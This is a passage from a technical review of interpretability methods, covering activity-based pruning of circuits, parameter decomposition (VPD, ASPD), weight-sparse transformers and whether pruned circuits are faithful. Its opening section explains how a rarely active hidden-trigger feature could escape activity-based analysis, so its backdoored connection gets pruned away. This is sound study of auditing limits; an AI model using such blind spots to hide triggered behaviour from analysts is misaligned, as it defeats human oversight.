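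The two ways of using recorded activity to prune a static result differ most in how they treat activity that was not recorded. Hybrid Pruning's opportunistic mode keeps the conservative static result for code that did not run, whereas ERA and TWERA give a score of zero to any pair of features that were never active together. ERA and TWERA are closer to the propagation-only mode, which takes all its facts from recorded runs. However, that mode still propagates those facts into code that did not run, while the scores provide no information about pairs outside the sample.

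Suppose a feature detects a hidden trigger and is active on one token in a billion. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness on 537 million tokens, and a sample of that size has a 58% chance of containing no token that activates the feature. In that case, every connection from the feature would have a score of zero, and an analyst who keeps only the highest-scoring connections would delete the one that causes the hidden behaviour.

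A more cautious score could copy the opportunistic mode. It would use the recorded activity only if both features were active in the sample, and otherwise leave the virtual weight unchanged. This would keep the trigger's connections, along with those of every other feature that was never active in the sample. The score would still be unsound for the same reason as in the squaring example. Two features can each be active thousands of times in a sample but never together until an attacker's prompt activates both.

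## Finding parts of the weights whose role holds across prompts

The note on interference weights in the Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. If so, the next step is to look for units that would let an analyst explain prompts one at a time and then combine the explanations into a description of the whole network.

In a program, the instructions are parts whose role holds across runs. Suppose one run executes instructions A and B, and another executes B and C. If an analyst blanks out everything except A, B and C, the program still reproduces both runs, because an instruction that a run never reaches has no effect on it. The analyst can therefore merge the logs of which instructions each run executed. A similar log of which weights a transformer used wouldn't help, because every prompt uses all of them. Parameter decomposition therefore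 tries to split the weights into parts so that a given prompt leaves some of them unused.

### Splitting a matrix into simple parts

Bushnaq and colleagues developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

```
W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ
```

Given an input x, subcomponent c computes the inner product v_c · x and adds that multiple of u_c to the output, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix, and training keeps Δ small. A transcoder, by contrast, may compute its output in a way the original MLP could not.

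A second network, trained together with the subcomponents, uses the original model's activations to assign each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. Multiplying the subcomponent by any number from g to 1 should leave the model's output unchanged. A subcomponent can therefore be scaled down or removed entirely if its g is 0, but has to stay as it is if its g is 1.

Training pushes the importances down while requiring the output to stay nearly the same for all permitted multipliers. VPD can't try every combination of multipliers, so it samples some at random and searches for the most damaging ones by gradient ascent. It also penalizes subcomponents that are important on many tokens, which discourages it from combining unrelated mechanisms in one subcomponent.

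VPD builds on two earlier methods. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) introduced splitting a network's weights into sparsely used parts that add up to the original. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) reduced the computation this required and tested the parts with random ablations. Both papers mainly used toy models. VPD adds the search for damaging combinations and the penalty on frequent use.

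Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model that they had trained themselves. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 had more than a negligible average importance. At a typical token position, 205 had an importance above zero.

The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 when the researchers kept only the important subcomponents at each position. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so these subcomponents leave out a lot of what it learned later.

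### The lookup-table decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues show why VPD has to test so many combinations by describing a decomposition that reproduces every output but explains nothing. It has one component for each data point, which by itself makes the network give the right output on that point. Each of these components has importance 1 on its own data point and 0 on all others. One more component, with importance 0 everywhere, brings the sum to the original weights.

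For example, suppose a network has a single weight and computes y = 3x. For four data points, the lookup table contains four components of 3 each and a remainder of −9. At the first data point, where x = 1, the correct output is 3:

| Components switched on | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 |
| First and second | 6 | 6 |
| First, second and third | 9 | 9 |
| All four and the remainder | 3 | 3 |

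The output is correct with everything on and with every supposedly unimportant component off, so the lookup table would pass a test that only switches those components off together. But leaving the second component on doubles the output at the first data point, so it does have a role there. Testing other combinations exposes the error, and the decomposition that passes has a single component of 3, which every data point uses.

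Someone could build a lookup table from a real network's outputs without looking at the weights. The table wouldn't show how the network computed those outputs, and it would fail on new inputs.

Transcoders have a milder version of this problem, called feature splitting, in which a larger transcoder replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders more features, the number in use grew roughly in proportion. But the number of VPD subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, even when they made eight times as many available.

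Robustness to every combination would also allow analysts to merge explanations. Let S₁ be the important subcomponents on input x₁ and S₂ those on input x₂, and let f(x | S) be the model's output on x when only the subcomponents in S are on. Then:

```
f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂)
f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)
```

If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of subcomponents that are important on prompts x₁ and x₂, then any subcomponent in S₂ but not in S₁ is unimportant on x₁, so switching it on should not change the output for x₁. The same property lets an analyst merge two logs of a program. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to explain single prompts first, then combine those explanations to cover narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model.

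But the property doesn't improve coverage. A third prompt may need a subcomponent that is in neither S₁ nor S₂, and we can only find out by running the model on that prompt and calculating the importances.

### From a static pattern to a causal test

Splitting the query and key matrices also splits every attention score into contributions from pairs of subcomponents. For a token at position i attending to one at position j:

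```
score = Σ_c Σ_c′ (v_c · x_i) × (u_cᵀ R u_c′) × (v_c′ · x_j)
```

Here c is a query subcomponent, c′ is a key subcomponent, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance. Bushnaq and colleagues rescale it to compare pairs, and call the result the static interaction strength. The whole product, which also depends on the prompt, is the data-dependent interaction strength.

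Calculating the static strength requires some recorded activity. Reversing the signs of a subcomponent's u and v leaves its matrix uvᵀ unchanged but reverses the sign of the middle factor, so that factor alone does not show whether a pair raises or lowers attention. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore check whether v · x is usually positive or negative on tokens where the subcomponent is important, which they admit is a slight cheat.

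They used both measures to study how the model attends to the previous token. In the second attention layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on that token, and several other heads put a smaller share on it. The layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which form 720 pairs. The researchers started with the largest query subcomponent, which is important on 96.7% of tokens, and the largest key subcomponent, which is important on 99.8%.

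The static strength of this pair is high at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in several heads. This suggested that the pair directs attention to recent tokens and that the mechanism is spread across heads. Two experiments tested the idea:

- Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended there strongly. Ablating any of the other query subcomponents made no noticeable difference.
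- Removing only the pair's contribution from the attention scores on individual prompts eliminated attention to recent tokens in the same way.

The second experiment is more specific, because the query subcomponent also works with other key subcomponents. For example, it and a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks together direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text.

The strength of static interactions between subcomponents can also explain why a subcomponent matters only in some contexts. One query subcomponent responds strongly to most forms of "to be", but is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here". It has a strong static interaction with just two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". Neither key subcomponent is active in "he is", so the query subcomponent has little effect there. Static analysis identified the right key subcomponents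 but missed a mistake that appeared in runs on particular prompts, where the query subcomponent and the key subcomponent for "it" sometimes attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### How well the roles hold

If a subcomponent has the same role on every prompt, an analyst should be able to edit it and predict the effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that is important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its write direction so that the model would predict "o" next and produce a surprised face.

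The edit had the intended effect, but it also changed other predictions. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard way to train a small adjustment to a weight matrix. An adjustment trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on text near emoticons, but more elsewhere. One trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit in both places. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case, because the model has a few subcomponents that deal almost exclusively with emoticons.

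The search for damaging ablations gave more serious results. It changed only the multipliers that the importances permitted, and the researchers measured how far the output moved from the original model's:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the ablated model gives the tokens the original model predicts less than half the probability that the original gives them, as a geometric average. After 320 steps, the ablated model no longer reproduces the original's predictions. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal, and the rule for merging explanations can fail.

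Bushnaq and colleagues think that better training could make the decomposition more robust, but they don't want complete robustness. Suppose 10,000 unused subcomponents each shift a logit by 0.01, half up and half down. Turning on a random half typically moves the logit by about 0.5, but an adversary that turns on only those that push it up can move it by 50. This decomposition would fail if it had to withstand every combination, even though each unused subcomponent has almost no effect. To limit such attacks, the researchers make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of text, so it cannot adapt them to one prompt.

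They say they don't know how much robustness is enough, but suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations analysts are likely to perform, on the inputs those analysts care about. That is a reasonable standard for studying ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that the decomposition will hold on rare inputs, where interactions between supposedly unused parts might matter.

VPD explains an existing model, since its parts and the remainder add up to that model's weights. But the model has 67 million parameters, which is very small for a language model, and the explanations are incomplete because they are still attribution graphs rather than computational graphs.

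### Decomposing a matrix in Qwen-3-8B

A different method works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, pair every subcomponent with a feature of the residual stream. In activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), a subcomponent is on only when its feature is active:

```
Wx ≈ Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c        g_c = 1 if feature c is active, otherwise 0
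```

ASPD learns the features and subcomponents together, training the features to reconstruct the residual stream and the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output. VPD's training also depends on the model's final output, so its learning signal has to pass through every later layer. ASPD compares outputs at the matrix itself, which makes it practical for deeper models.

Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on one attention matrix in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B. In one test, a language model received four texts on which a subcomponent was active and one taken from a different subcomponent, and had to find the odd one out. It succeeded 57% of the time for ASPD and 22% for VPD, compared with 20% for guessing. In another test, the researchers removed the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature and measured the ratio of the change in that feature to the change in all others. With ASPD, this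 ratio was 6.7 times as high as for a random edit, and with VPD it was 0.9 times as high.

These results show that ASPD's parts are easier to recognise and edit, at least in that matrix, but not that explanations of different prompts can be combined. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that unused parts have no effect. When they tried adding these requirements, their scores changed little or got worse.

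Without them, the lookup table becomes possible again. In the one-weight example, four components, each equal to 3 and active on one data point, satisfy the formula perfectly. Requiring the features to reconstruct the residual stream makes this extreme case less likely but does not rule out feature splitting. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, and transcoders split features.

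ASPD therefore describes what an existing matrix does on recorded text, using parts that need not add up to that matrix. Some of its claims can still be checked against the original weights. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 subcomponents and examined the circuit that predicts which of two people receives an object. When they subtracted one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent from the weights of a head known to help the model avoid the repeated name, the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared. In another head, they found only a subcomponent for tokens that follow any name, although the mechanism has to distinguish a token after "John" from one after another name.

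### Training a model with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a new model whose own weights are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

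In a weight-sparse model, most direct connections between neurons and residual channels are exactly zero, and a zero weight has no effect on any prompt. The list of direct connections that an analyst can read off without running the model is therefore sound and short, unlike the full table of virtual weights between transcoder features. In the forum comment *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls weight sparsity a straightforward way to avoid interference weights, but adds that the models are very expensive to train.

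Gao and colleagues gave their models 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. For a sparse and a dense model with the same overall loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. (A dense model is an ordinary one, with few zero weights.)

One circuit uses nine connections to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The circuit's parts have 41 connections in total, so the other 32 lead elsewhere in the network.

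The researchers used another circuit to predict a failure. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with "]" or "]]" by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. A nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens has an average of 0.05, the same as a flat list with one in 20. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and the whole network did. Extra opening brackets in earlier lines also caused it to produce "]]" for a flat list. An explanation based on some prompts thus correctly predicted the model's behavior on very different ones.

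### When a single weight matters

A short list of connections is useful only if an analyst can find out what each one does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when individual MLP weights matter, without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those positions. They then tested the rule in two separate runs, restoring the weight only where the rule applied in one and only where it didn't in the other.

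A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied reversed at least 75% of the damage and restoring it elsewhere reversed no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight on those tokens reversed all the damage, and restoring it elsewhere reversed none.

| Model | Passed on one sample of new text | Passed reliably on ten samples |
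|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover nonzero weights only. Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still had no rule that worked reliably. Some may have a role that the rules could not express, because the rules described nearby tokens and could not refer to meaning or keep track of an open string. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that a successful rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. They tested the rules on new text from the same source as the text used to write them, so the roles may not hold on unusual prompts.

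### Readable circuits that the model does not use

Even in a sparse model, the circuit researchers extract may differ from the one the model uses. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced most of Gao and colleagues' main results on small models trained on stories, but found several problems with the pruned circuits.

One test used the meaningless task of predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn the task. The real task of predicting "he" or "she" needed about ten nodes.

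In another pruned circuit, a head attended equally to every token, though in the full model it attended mainly to the name. The pruned version still worked because the signals it copied were strong only on names. Elsewhere, one node was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model.

Drori also tested whether the circuits worked on new prompts. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. If the two names always have opposite genders, a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When the genders match, as in "when Rita was at the store, Mia urged", only the first rule gives the right answer. The full model was right on 81% of these prompts. Drori pruned it 100 times using only names of opposite genders, and many of the circuits that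 did well on such names were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. He later suggested that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. He blames these failures on the pruning method and does not treat them as evidence against sparse training. The zeros in the weights are still facts about the model, but the pruned circuit is a more readable substitute for it.

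The cause resembles the flaw in the lookup table. Pruning requires the circuit to work when everything else is off, so it can remove parts that matter but happen to cancel each other out. A commenter on Drori's post reports the same problem in graphs made by parameter decomposition, and recommends ablating random or adversarial subsets instead.

Bushnaq and colleagues studied how their model closes an angle bracket in "< u , v". When they pruned with everything else switched off, they were left with 14 subcomponents that predicted ">", but the prediction failed completely under adversarial ablation. When they used adversarial ablation during pruning, a similar prediction earlier in the same text needed 162 subcomponents. Many of the small circuits in this literature may therefore be small partly because they were found with a weak test.

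### Connecting a sparse model to an existing one

Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse training to produce models as capable as the best dense ones. To explain an existing dense model, they propose training a sparse model alongside it. Learned maps called bridges translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. They train the maps to be accurate in both directions, and they also train for runs that switch from one model to the other partway through to match the dense model's predictions.

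The results with bridges are preliminary. The sparse model would be a substitute for the dense model, like the replacement model behind an attribution graph, and the bridges could match the dense model's predictions without matching its mechanism. Researchers would therefore need to test a circuit pruned from the sparse model against both models.
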